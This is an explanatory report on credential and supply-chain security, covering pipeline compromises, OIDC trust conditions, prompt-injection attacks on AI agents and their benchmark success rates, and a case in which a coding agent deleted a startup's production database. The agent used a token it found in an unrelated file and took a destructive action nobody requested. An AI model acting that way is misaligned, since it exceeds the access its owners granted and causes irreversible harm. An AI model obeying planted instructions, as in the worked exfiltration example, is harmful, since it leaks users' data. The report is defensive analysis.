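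In March 2019 an attacker used a role that could list and read Capital One's storage to copy more than 700 folders. The bank learned of the theft in July from an outsider's tip, and put the number of people affected at about 100 million in the United States and 6 million in Canada. Expiring credentials would have done little to stop the attacker, who could send the same request to the metadata service again for new ones. In November 2019 AWS introduced a version of the service that requires an extra step, which most misdirected requests cannot complete.

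### Why teams avoid rotation

Rotation means replacing a credential with a new one and disabling the old one. This limits the lifetime of keys that would otherwise never expire. A common target is to rotate keys every 90 days, but few organisations meet it.

The *2026 SANS State of Identity Threats & Defenses Survey Insights Event* (2026), from the security training provider SANS Institute, reports that 92% of organisations do not rotate most of their non-human credentials on a 90-day cycle. The survey covered more than 500 professionals, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Governance Gaps Emerge as AI Agents Drive 76% Increase in NHIs*.

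The 92% appears to be everyone outside the 8% who rotate more than three-quarters of their service credentials every 90 days. *SANS 2026 ITDR Report* (Greene, 2026) found that 59% of respondents rotate fewer than half, and another 15% don't know their rate. If these groups don't overlap, about 18% rotate between half and three-quarters but are still counted in the 92%. A fairer summary is that about a quarter of organisations rotate at least half of their service credentials every 90 days and most of the others rotate fewer.

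According to SANS, teams fear that changing a credential will break a service account and cause downtime. The fear is reasonable, given how many copies exist. To rotate a key safely, a team must create a second one, put it everywhere the first is used, check that nothing still relies on the first, and only then disable it. AWS lets a user hold two access keys at once for this purpose. Any program the team missed fails as soon as the old key is disabled, and everyone knows who caused the failure. Leaving the old key in place usually causes no visible problem, and any theft may come years later.

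Owners often leave exposed keys active even after a warning. Demir and colleagues emailed the organisations whose keys they had found and then checked the sites every day. Within two weeks, the number of exposed credentials had fallen by 50%, but the number that still worked had fallen by only 26%. Removing a key from a page doesn't make it safe, because archives and caches keep old copies. The researchers suggest that some owners thought removal was enough, while others used the same key for several purposes, which made it harder to revoke.

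Some owners also misjudged what their keys could do. A developer of firmware for drones and toys first replied that an exposed GitHub token could only read public code, but the token had full access and the developer revoked it. Another organisation deliberately kept its exposed AWS key because the key could only add records to a single data stream. The worst outcome was junk data and a higher bill, a risk the organisation accepted.

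### What rotation fixes

The value of rotation depends on how long a theft would otherwise go unnoticed. The table applies the exposure-window formula to Mandiant's two medians, assuming that a theft is equally likely at any point in a credential's life and that the owner revokes the credential the day the theft is discovered.

| Credential | Average window if the owner discovers the theft after 14 days | Average window if the owner discovers it after 122 days |
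|---|---|---|
| Key that never expires | 14 days | 122 days |
| Key replaced every 90 days | about 13 days | 45 days |
| Key replaced every week | 3.5 days | 3.5 days |
| One-hour token | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |

Replacing credentials every 90 days barely helps when the owner finds the intruder within two weeks, because it cuts short only thefts in the last 14 days of the cycle. It helps more against patient spies, and most against forgotten copies of credentials. A 90-day cycle would have replaced the AWS keys from the 2022 leak about a dozen times before the intruder tried them. After the Drift theft, Cloudflare started replacing the secrets of the services connected to its Salesforce account every week.

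Rotating a key doesn't help if the thief can still read the place where the new key is stored. An intruder inside Drift's token store could have taken each replacement as it arrived. Rotation also doesn't correct the mistake that exposed the key. A build tool that copies the old key into a public file will do the same with the new one. Demir and colleagues found that the number of exposed credentials rose again from 706 to 1,019 between two weeks and six months after their emails, probably because owners had republished them by accident.

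Rotating a credential, like setting it to expire, does not change its permissions. The more thorough remedy is to store no long-lived keys and let each program obtain a short-lived credential when it needs one, as build pipelines do with federated trust. But an attacker who controls the pipeline can also obtain these credentials.

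## How a build pipeline can lead to administrator access

In a 2025 intrusion that Mandiant investigated, an attacker went from one developer's stolen token to full control of the victim's AWS environment in less than 72 hours. The attacker gained this control through the company's build pipeline, even though the pipeline's cloud credentials were short-lived.

### What a pipeline must be able to do

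Suppose the retailer wants to add a web page where customers can look up old invoices. The release needs a program to serve the page, a machine to run it on and a network rule that lets visitors reach it. Developers usually list these resources in a template, which the pipeline passes to a service that creates them. On AWS that service is CloudFormation, and the group of resources it creates from one template is called a stack.

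The new program also needs a role to read the invoices, so the pipeline must be able to create roles and attach policies to them. AWS's ready-made AdministratorAccess policy allows nearly every operation in the account. A pipeline that can attach any policy to a new role can attach that one, which makes it an administrator in practice. Security specialists call this privilege escalation, meaning the use of existing permissions to obtain ones that nobody granted.

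The pipeline takes its instructions from a file that developers can edit. On GitHub Actions, GitHub's pipeline service, this file is called a workflow and is stored in the repository with the code. A developer who can edit the workflow can decide what the pipeline does in the retailer's AWS account, even if they have no access to the account themselves.

### How a cloud checks a pipeline's identity

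With federated trust, AWS accepts GitHub's signed statement of which pipeline is running, so the retailer needn't store a key at GitHub. GitHub's *OpenID Connect* describes the exchange in four steps:

1. An administrator registers GitHub in the AWS account as an issuer of identity tokens and creates a role for the pipeline. A trust policy lists who can take on the role, and a permissions policy lists what the role can do.
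2. Whenever a job runs, GitHub generates an identity token for that job alone.
3. The job sends the token to AWS.
4. AWS checks the token against the trust policy and returns temporary credentials for the role.

GitHub signs the token with a private key, and AWS uses the matching public key to confirm that GitHub issued it and nobody has altered it. In the token, the issuer claim identifies GitHub, the audience claim identifies the system the token is for, and the subject claim identifies the pipeline, usually by organisation, repository and branch. Other claims give the account that started the run, the version of the code and the expiry time. GitHub's sample token expires five minutes after issue.

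### What broad and narrow conditions let in

The signature and the issuer don't show whose pipeline is requesting access, because GitHub issues tokens to all its customers from the same address. The trust policy therefore also needs a condition on the subject. Without one, according to AWS's *Create a role for OpenID Connect federation (console)*, pipelines in organisations outside the customer's control can assume the role. The table shows the effect of different conditions for a retailer whose GitHub organisation is called "retailer". An asterisk matches anything.

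| Condition on the subject | Pipelines that can obtain the role |
|---|---|
| None | Any on GitHub, including strangers' |
| `repo:retailer/*` | Any in the retailer's organisation |
| `repo:retailer/web-shop:*` | Any in one repository, on any branch |
| `repo:retailer/web-shop:ref:refs/heads/main` | Those running on that repository's main branch |
| `repo:retailer/web-shop:environment:production` | Jobs that use the "production" environment, which the retailer can restrict to approved branches |

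The organisation-wide condition is the easiest to create in the AWS console. The form requires an organisation name, but if the administrator leaves the repository and branch blank, AWS fills in a wildcard for both. Every repository in the organisation can then assume the role, including practice repositories.

AWS now rejects new trust policies for GitHub that have no condition on the pipeline's identity. It runs this check only when a customer creates or edits a policy, according to its *Identity-provider controls for shared OIDC providers*. An older role that accepts any pipeline on GitHub will therefore keep doing so until someone edits its policy.

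Even a narrow condition could let in a stranger if it relied on names. Until 2026, GitHub's default subject identified the organisation and repository only by name. If the retailer gave up its GitHub name, a new owner could register it, recreate the repository and obtain the same subject (GitHub, 2026). To prevent this, GitHub added permanent identification numbers to the subject.

The first version joined each name to its number with a hyphen, which GitHub also allows in names. The retailer's organisation might have become "retailer-123" in the new format, but someone else could then have registered an organisation with that name and kept the old format. BoostSecurity's *Sleeper Squats* describes how its researcher reported the flaw and GitHub disabled the feature. The current version uses the @ sign, which can't appear in GitHub names. GitHub applies it to repositories created after 15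 July 2026, while existing ones keep the old format unless their owners opt in, rename them or transfer them.

Narrow conditions also take work to maintain. *Establishing Workload Identity for Zero Trust CI/CD* (2025) argues that separate role mappings for each job or repository become hard to scale and audit. GitHub's *OpenID Connect reference* describes two options that could help. A company can label its repositories, for instance by department, and write one condition for the label. It can also require jobs to use a particular shared workflow, so that someone who adds a new pipeline to a trusted repository could obtain the role only for the steps in that workflow.

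### The UNC6426 intrusion

The intrusion began in the pipeline of another organisation, the makers of Nx. Nx is a popular tool for building JavaScript software, published through npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity* gives Nx's own account of the attack in August 2025. One of Nx's workflows checked the titles of pull requests, which are changes that outsiders propose to a project. It ran with the project's permissions and inserted the title into a script without making it safe. An attacker submitted a pull request whose title contained commands, and the workflow ran them.

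The workflow should not have had permission to change the project's code. GitHub made read-only access the default for new repositories in February 2023, but Nx's repository still had the old setting. The attacker used the workflow's token to replace a script and start the release workflow, and so obtained Nx's npm publishing token. Malicious versions were then available for four hours. Nx has about 6 million installs a week, which would average about 140,000 in four hours, though not all would have fetched a malicious version.

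Google Cloud then traces the attack to an unnamed Mandiant client. An employee opened a code editor with an Nx plugin. The plugin triggered an update, which ran QUIETVAULT, the credential-stealing program that also used AI tools to search machines. It found the employee's GitHub personal access token and uploaded it to a public repository. The permission at fault let an installation script read whatever the employee could read. Google recommends package managers that block such scripts, or a sandbox that isolates them.

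Later that day, the attackers used the token to enter the company's GitHub environment. It worked across that environment, not just in the repositories the employee needed. Google says a token limited to specific repositories would have restricted the attackers' next moves.

Two days after the infection, the group Google tracks as UNC6426 began exploring the company's repositories. It used a tool that plants malicious pipelines to extract stored secrets, and obtained the credentials of a GitHub service account. The failure at this stage was that the pipeline system let someone with one employee's access get the credentials of a more powerful account.

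On the third day after the infection, UNC6426 used the service account to request the company's deployment role on AWS. GitHub issued a valid identity token, the role's trust policy accepted the request, and AWS returned temporary credentials for the production environment. Google doesn't give the policy's conditions, so it is unclear whether a narrower policy would have blocked the request. A rule allowing only reviewed code to use the role might have stopped an intruder who could start pipelines but not approve changes.

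The role could also create CloudFormation stacks and other roles. UNC6426 submitted a template whose only action was to create a new role with the AdministratorAccess policy. CloudFormation requires callers to acknowledge that a template will create roles, but this only protects against accidents, and the intruder gave the acknowledgement.

Google blames this deployment role's excessive permissions. It advises against permanent permission to create roles or attach policies, and says a pipeline that only updates existing systems should not be able to create stacks. The restriction on roles matters more, because an update to an existing stack can also add new resources.

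With administrator access, UNC6426 copied files from storage, decrypted application keys and destroyed production virtual machines and databases. It also renamed all the company's internal GitHub repositories and made them public. The company detected the activity three days after the infection and quickly removed the intruder. This limited the intruder's time but came too late to prevent the damage, which by Google's timeline happened the same day. Google argues that a perimeter around the production data would have blocked even the new administrator role.

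Other victims of the Nx attack also had their repositories renamed and exposed. The security company Wiz counted more than 190 affected users or organisations and more than 3,000 repositories in this second wave, according to The Hacker News (2025). Wiz could not confirm that the same attackers were responsible, because the first wave had leaked the tokens publicly, so anyone could have collected them.

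### Why expiry did not help

Like the Capital One attacker, UNC6426 could get new credentials whenever it wanted, in this case by starting another pipeline run, so the expiry time made little difference.

The new administrator role gave UNC6426 access that did not depend on the pipeline. Whoever creates a role also writes its trust policy, so the intruder could choose who was allowed to assume it. Ending the company's trust in GitHub would not have removed the role.

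Federated trust still has advantages over a stored key. An intruder can't use the role just by copying the secrets stored in GitHub, because none of them is a key to AWS. They have to run a trusted pipeline, and each run leaves a record at both GitHub and AWS. But the company has to protect every credential that can change or start the pipeline, including in this case a token on a developer's computer, as carefully as it would an AWS administrator's key.

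### Packages that spread themselves

In September 2025 the first version of Shai-Hulud, a worm (a program that copies itself from victim to victim), spread through npm using stolen publishing tokens. Its November successor left the stolen data that GitGuardian analysed. According to Akamai's *Mini Shai-Hulud*, the September worm stole a developer's publishing token, listed every package the token could change, added its own code to them and republished them. Developers who installed the new versions could have their own tokens stolen, allowing the worm to spread to their packages too. The worm compromised more than 180 packages.

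Some attackers who used malicious npm packages also set up a way to return to the pipeline. In one of Mandiant's cases, the packages installed a GitHub workflow and a runner, the program that runs pipeline jobs.

GitHub, which owns npm, responded with *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain*, which limited developers to three ways of publishing: from their own computers with two-factor authentication, with tokens that last no more than seven days, or through trusted publishing. Trusted publishing uses federated trust with npm instead of a cloud provider. The pipeline presents an identity token, and npm returns a short-lived publishing credential. Nx switched to trusted publishing after the August attack and added a manual approval with a second factor for each release.

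In May 2026 attackers got around trusted publishing in much the same way as UNC6426 got around short-lived cloud credentials. They targeted TanStack, a popular set of tools for building web applications. A pull request from outside the project triggered a workflow that could write to its build cache, where the pipeline keeps files to speed up later runs. The attackers put malicious code there. Eight hours later, a maintainer merged an ordinary change, and the release workflow loaded the cache and ran the code. The code took the pipeline's identity token from memory and exchanged it at npm for publishing credentials.

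The attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages without stealing a stored npm token, according to The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages* (2026). The packages also had valid provenance, a signed record of the pipeline that built them. The malicious Nx versions had lacked provenance, which is how Nx knew they had not come from its pipeline. TanStack's own pipeline did build the malicious packages, so their provenance was accurate but gave users no warning. A manual approval step like Nx's would have required a person to approve the release, though a maintainer expecting a routine release might have done so.

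Akamai found that the May worm also left a program running in the background that wiped the user's home directory if someone revoked the stolen token. Victims therefore had to remove the program before revoking the token, which gave the thief longer to use it.

A separate worm, IronWorm, used the same exchange of identity tokens to publish packages. SC Media's *IronWorm malware, similar to Shai-Hulud, hits 57 projects across 9 organizations* describes 57 malicious commits, all from one compromised GitHub account. The attacker disguised some of them as routine changes by Claude or automated update tools.

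### The supply-chain campaigns of 2026

The largest known campaign started with Trivy, a software vulnerability scanner made by Aqua Security. Many companies run it in their pipelines, where it can reach the same secrets as the other steps. LeMagIT's *Trivy, KICS, LiteLLM* reports that a group called TeamPCP exploited a weak configuration in Trivy's pipeline in late February 2026 and obtained a privileged token. Aqua replaced its credentials in early March but missed some, and the attackers regained control.

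The attackers then changed 75 of the 77 version labels on Trivy's GitHub component to point to malicious code. Pipelines that requested one of those versions received the malicious code, which collected credentials before running the normal scan. Aqua advises users to specify a component by its full hash, which is calculated from the component's contents and so cannot be pointed at different contents.

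One victim was the European Commission. On 19 March the attackers obtained an AWS key with management rights over other Commission accounts, according to CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions. They used it to create a second key for an existing user, so revoking only the first would not have removed them. The Commission detected the breach on 24 March and revoked the access the next day. It found no sign that the attackers had moved into its other accounts, according to Help Net Security's *Trivy supply chain attack enabled European Commission cloud breach* (2026).

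Reports put the stolen data at either 340 GB or 92 GB, which SANS Internet Storm Center gives as the uncompressed and compressed sizes. The data may concern 42 Commission departments and 29 other EU bodies that used the same web hosting service, so one stolen key may have exposed 71 clients.

This overlap makes it hard to say how many organisations the campaign affected. Australian police estimate that it hit more than 1,000 and that the attackers stole over 500,000 credentials and at least 300 GB of data, according to Help Net Security's *Two alleged TeamPCP hackers arrested over global supply chain attacks* (2026). TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* gives a figure of more than 2,500 organisations for the attack on LiteLLM alone. LiteLLM is a tool for connecting programs to language models, and TeamPCP compromised it after Trivy. The police figures are probably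 minimums, since the Commission's data alone exceeds 300 GB when uncompressed.

Police in Western Australia arrested two men on 26 August, charged them with a combined 14 offences and allege that they were principal members of TeamPCP (Martin, 2026, *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree*). The group is also suspected of the TanStack attack, but Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, says there is no indication that it created the original Shai-Hulud worm. TeamPCP copied the worm, and its original authors remain unknown.

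Between March and July 2026, GitHub changed npm and GitHub Actions to make these attacks harder. *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions* (Ose and Steindler, 2026) summarises the changes. InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) notes that many of them alter default settings instead of adding options. That matters because Nx had kept an unsafe default for more than two years after GitHub replaced it for new projects.

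The debate in InfoQ's title is whether to delay using new releases or rely on signatures. The 2025 and 2026 attacks support delay, at least as a first defence. A one-day wait would have avoided the malicious Nx versions, which were available for only four hours, whereas TanStack's malicious versions passed the signature check.

Attacks continued after GitHub's changes. In early August a worm called ChainDrop compromised more than 400 npm packages with a combined total of over two billion monthly installs (Muncaster, 2026, *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*). The install count doesn't measure how many machines the worm infected, since one company's pipeline may install the same package thousands of times a month.

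Poireault (2026), in *New Supply Chain Attack Compromises Tens of Thousands of GitHub Repos*, reported that attackers had planted a malicious workflow in tens of thousands of repositories in the autumn, including some of Uber's. The workflow stole pipeline secrets and cloud credentials only in the repositories where it ran. Zorz (2026), in *Check your GitHub repos*, reported that it ran in more than 1,800.

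## How planted instructions turn an AI agent against its owner

Outsiders got the Nx and TanStack pipelines to run malicious code by submitting a pull request, without stealing a credential first. AI agents are vulnerable to a similar attack, called prompt injection, that requires no programming mistake. An agent takes instructions in ordinary language, so an attacker may be able to direct it by planting a sentence in something it will read, such as an email, a web page or a comment in a file.

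### How an agent differs from a service account

The retailer's invoice program sends the same kind of request every night. Nothing written on an invoice can change that, because the program only adds up the totals.

Suppose the retailer also sets up an agent to deal with suppliers' emails. The developer gives it tools, which are functions that the agent's software can run for the language model. These tools search the mailbox, open invoices in cloud storage, look up orders and send email. The model, rather than the developer, chooses each step, based on the employee's request and everything it has read so far, including emails that the developer never saw.

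In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) list five traits that distinguish agents from other AI systems. Agents break a goal into steps, call outside tools, carry out intermediate steps without approval for each one, change things in other systems, and adjust their plans to the results.

This makes permissions harder to set, because the agent needs enough of them to handle any request an employee might reasonably make, while the invoice program needs only one.

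Agents can also pass work to other agents. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) warns that these sub-agents may have their own credentials, memories and hidden instructions, so the authority a user originally gave can drift as work is passed along. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written with five partner agencies, adds that if one agent fully trusts another, an attacker who compromises the second can affect the first. A planted instruction may therefore reach an agent that never read the original email, as a request from an agent it trusts.

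### From a planted sentence to an authorised request

An attack on the retailer's agent could go as follows:

1. An employee asks the agent to check the day's supplier emails against the orders.
2. The agent's software fetches the emails and adds their text to the model's input, after the developer's instructions and the employee's request.
3. One email contains a sentence, perhaps in white letters on a white background, that tells the reader to send recent invoices to an outside address. The model treats this as part of its task.
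4. The model writes a call to the storage tool that names the invoices. The agent's software runs the call and signs the request with the agent's own credential.
5. AWS matches the signature to the agent's role, finds a policy that lets the role read invoices, and returns them.
6. The model calls the email tool, which sends the invoices out. It then gives the employee an ordinary summary of the day's emails.

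The attacker never held a credential or signed in, and AWS correctly authorised the request under the retailer's policies. Measures against stolen keys, such as multifactor authentication and short-lived credentials, don't help because the request comes from the correct principal.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 gives a similar example and notes that the attacker doesn't need to pick a victim, since the same email can go to a thousand inboxes. Any agent that can both read private data and act on a user's behalf is at risk.

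### The confused deputy

This kind of failure predates AI agents. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a case at Tymshare, which rented out computer time. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file to receive debugging information. Tymshare let the compiler write to the compiler's own directory so that it could record usage statistics, but that directory also held the company's billing records.

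One customer named the billing file as the place to write debugging information. The operating system checked whether the compiler had permission to write to that file. It did, so the compiler overwrote the billing records.

Hardy's explanation was that the compiler had authority from Tymshare to write statistics and authority from the customer to write the customer's files, but no way to indicate which it was using. He proposed that the customer pass the compiler a "capability", which combines a reference to a file with the right to write to it. A customer without the right to write to the billing file could not have passed a capability for it.

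Like the compiler, an agent has legitimate authority but takes some of its input from people without that authority, and the access check covers only the agent. Surapani and colleagues classify prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy in which the agent acts on untrusted content with the user's authority. They note that an agent needs permission to use a mailbox, but strangers can write to it.

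The comparison fails on how the deputy gets confused. Hardy's compiler was designed to take a file name, and it received one. The same name would have caused the same damage every time, so a programmer could find the fault, fix it and test the fix. The fault in the Nx workflow can be found, fixed and tested too, because programmers have reliable ways to keep a pull request's title separate from commands.

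A language model receives the developer's instructions, the employee's request and the supplier's email as one sequence of text. Developers train models to give less weight to instructions in emails and web pages, which makes the models less likely to follow them but doesn't guarantee that they won't. OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

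Hardy's remedy also helps less with agents. The retailer could give its agent only the authority that one task needs, but checking suppliers' emails may require both reading invoices and sending replies. An attacker could then misuse the authority that the employee meant to grant. An attacker can also plant instructions to use any of the agent's tools, whereas Hardy's customer could only choose where one file went.

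### Agents hijacked in real products

In 2025 Noma Security described an attack called ForcedLeak, in which its researchers hijacked an agent on Agentforce, Salesforce's service for building agents that work with customer records. Many companies have a web form where potential customers leave their details, and Salesforce turns each entry into a record. The researchers typed instructions into the description box of one of these forms. When an employee later asked the agent about that entry, the agent followed the instructions, looked up other customer data and put it in the web address of an image. Loading the image sent the data to a site the researchers controlled.

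Salesforce limited which sites the agent's output could contact, but its list of allowed sites still included a domain whose registration had lapsed, and the researchers bought it for about $5. Salesforce began enforcing a stricter list in September 2025. The attack was a demonstration, and the agent had valid access to the data throughout.

In July 2025 an attacker planted instructions in Amazon Q, AWS's coding assistant, telling it to delete users' files and AWS resources. The attacker used a GitHub token with excessive permissions to add code containing the instructions to the assistant's code editor extension, and AWS released the altered version. The agent would have deleted the files and resources using each developer's own credentials, but AWS reported that a syntax error stopped the code from running and that no customer resources were affected.

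With no figures for hijacked agents in the breach data, most of the evidence on how often injection works comes from tests.

### A public competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition run by the security company Gray Swan with government institutes and AI developers. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models. In each of the 41 scenarios, the model was partway through a task such as sorting emails, fixing code or approving bookings on a screen. The attacker could insert text in one place, for example in an email or a file.

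A successful attack usually had to make the model take a particular harmful action and leave no sign of it in the final reply. The organisers required concealment because users tend to read only that reply, and the full record of an agent's tool calls is too long for most people to check.

Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. The number of successes grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so the attackers showed no sign of running out of ideas.

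Dziemian and colleagues treat these rates as an upper bound on what an attacker could achieve with a single message. Participants could see the conversation and knew which action to aim for, while a real attacker would have to guess or find out. But the rates also understate how often models did harm, because they leave out most cases in which the model took the harmful action and its reply revealed the attack. The more resistant models took the harmful action in 1% to 3% of attempts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in about 16%.

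Attacks often carried over from one model to another. Those that had worked on Opus 4.5 also worked on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time, but none of those that had worked on Alibaba's much weaker Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. One template, with only small changes, succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models. An attacker therefore doesn't always need to know which model a company uses.

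### Newer models

The models in that competition are now about a year old. Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI company Reflection. Gray Swan also turns the attacks into a benchmark. For the version that Anthropic reported in September 2026, Gray Swan chose 1,804 attacks that had worked across several models.

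Fable 5.1 followed the planted instruction in about 0.1% of single attempts, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time. With 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 9.2% of the time against Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most other models. Gray Swan ran the tests, but conditions differed slightly because the Claude models had their standard misuse filters on, while other developers' models ran as the public uses them, with or without extra safeguards.

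Scores on such benchmarks depend heavily on the attacks they include. The Decoder reported in July that attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts. In September the figure for the same model was 4.8%, but by then the benchmark had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and the filter settings had changed.

Cheaper models also matter, because a company whose agent reads thousands of emails a day has a reason to use one. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's strongest models against attackers who adapt, but was less resistant than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on Gray Swan's benchmark. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark published in October, found an average attack success rate of 19.6% when a language model judged the results and 15.4% under fixed rules.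 It tested some models from 2024 and 2025, such as GPT-4o mini, so the average is a poor guide to the best current models and more relevant to companies that haven't upgraded.

### Attackers who adapt

A fixed set of known attacks can make a model look safer than it is, because real attackers change their approach when an attack fails. Anthropic therefore also uses Shade, a Gray Swan program that learns from its failures. For the coding tests, Gray Swan trains Shade on the test scenarios against earlier Claude models, then runs it against new models. The browser tests instead use attacks developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7.

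The table shows the results for Fable 5.1. The added safeguards are probes, which check tool results for planted instructions before the model acts on them. In the browser test, they also include a filter that blocks dangerous actions.

| Test | Attempts | Success without added safeguards | Success with them | Scenarios with at least one success, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier version of Shade | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 9.26% | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
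| Coding, stronger version of Shade | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 56.87% | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer's screen | 200 in each of 14 scenarios | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Web browser | 10 in each of 110 scenarios | 2.64% | 0% | 0 of 110 |

The two coding rows show how much a result depends on the attacker. The model and scenarios were the same, but a better-trained attacker succeeded about six times as often. Anthropic calls the stronger test highly permissive, because Shade practises on the same scenarios it will face, and doesn't expect real attackers to do as well. The zero for browsers is encouraging but may understate the risk, because nobody adapted those attacks to the new model or its safeguards.

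All the successful attacks in the stronger coding test were on requests answered by Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that takes over when a filter meant to stop people using Fable 5.1 for hacking is triggered. Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of the requests, which implies that the attack worked on roughly nine in ten of those. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. That doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the others, since the filter may have diverted the most dangerous ones. The combined figure matters most to a customer, and the safeguard against one kind of misuse seems to have made another kind easier.

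An AI agent that resists planted instructions in one kind of work may not resist them in another. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, according to VentureBeat. When it operated a computer's screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with safeguards. By September the pattern had reversed. Against Opus 5, only 0.18% of attempts on the screen succeeded, but the stronger coding attacker succeeded in 90.93% of attempts, or 18.21% with probes. The models and tests differ, so these figures don't show that coding agents became weaker. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test.

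### Many cheap attempts

An attacker who can try repeatedly needs only one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table applies this to the competition's highest and lowest rates and to Fable 5.1's benchmark rate of 0.07% (five successes in 7,124 attempts).

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
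|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5% | 59% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 0.07% | 0.7% | 7% | 50% |

A rate of 0.07% is a large improvement on 0.5%, but an attacker who sends a thousand emails still has an even chance that at least one will succeed. Emails cost almost nothing to send, and developing attacks is also cheap. The competition's $40,000 prize pool works out at less than $5 per successful attack, excluding the cost of running the models.

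Real attempts are not independent, however, because some scenarios are easy to attack and others resist repeated attempts, so the formula can overstate the risk to a single target. At Opus 4.6's rate of 17.8%, it predicts a 79% chance of success after eight attempts, but the real attacker needed 200 to reach that level.

The formula can also understate the risk, because an attacker can search for a working message in private and only then send it. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. An attacker who sent such a message to a thousand agents with the same model and a similar task could succeed hundreds of times, while a 0.07% success rate would give fewer than one success on average. In practice the rate would be lower than in the reruns, because the attacker seldom knows an agent's tools or what it has already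 read. Anthropic notes that repeated attempts on a live system raise the chance of detection, but a private search avoids that risk.

The damage from a successful attack depends on the agent's permissions. If the retailer's agent can only draft replies for an employee to send, one success in a thousand emails may produce a strange draft that the employee deletes. If it can read every invoice and email anyone, the same success rate could expose every supplier's accounts.

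## How AI agents do damage with no attacker involved

An AI agent can destroy data without anyone planting malicious instructions. During an ordinary task, it may hit an obstacle and choose a harmful workaround that its credentials allow. Among CISA's types of insider, such an agent resembles the careless employee more than the saboteur.

An agent has the access its owner deliberately grants, plus whatever access it gains from what it can read. An agent running on a developer's computer can usually open the developer's files and use any keys it finds there. In the best-documented case, the agent did its damage with a key that nobody had given it.

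### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS sells software that car-rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, a coding agent deleted the company's production database, the one its customers relied on. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gave this order of events on X the next day:

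1. Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It came across a credential that did not match.
2. It chose to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, the storage space in which PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway, keeps a customer's data.
3. It searched for a credential that would allow this and found a Railway token in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains.
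4. It sent Railway a single request to delete the volume. Railway accepted the token and deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. The volume held production data.

The deletion took nine seconds and also deleted the volume's backups. Crane's newest usable backup was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

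Railway later recovered the data. In its own statement, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab reports that PocketOS has all of it back. Leib (2026) reported on 30 April, in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, that Crane confirmed this. The lasting harm was therefore a long disruption and a lot of manual work. The OECD's incident tracker entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), has an AI-generated summary that records "significant data loss", which describes the first weekend but not the outcome.

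Accounts also differ on the credential. Smith (2026) wrote in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* that the agent had found an AWS key. Crane and Abdelwahab, who unlike Smith could check, both identify it as a Railway token.

### Four causes of one deletion

Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, so the model's choice was one cause. Crane had given it safety rules, but the one it later quoted prohibited only destructive commands in git, the tool that tracks changes to code. The rule's wording didn't cover a request to a hosting provider, though its purpose did.

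When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and had not checked. Crane treats this as a confession, but a language model composes such answers afterwards from the conversation, so this one is a plausible reconstruction rather than a record of what produced the action.

The agent could also reach the credential, which was long-lived and stored in a file on the developer's machine, like the thousands of working keys GitGuardian found in the Shai-Hulud data. If PocketOS had kept the token in a vault the agent couldn't open, the agent would have had to stop or ask for help.

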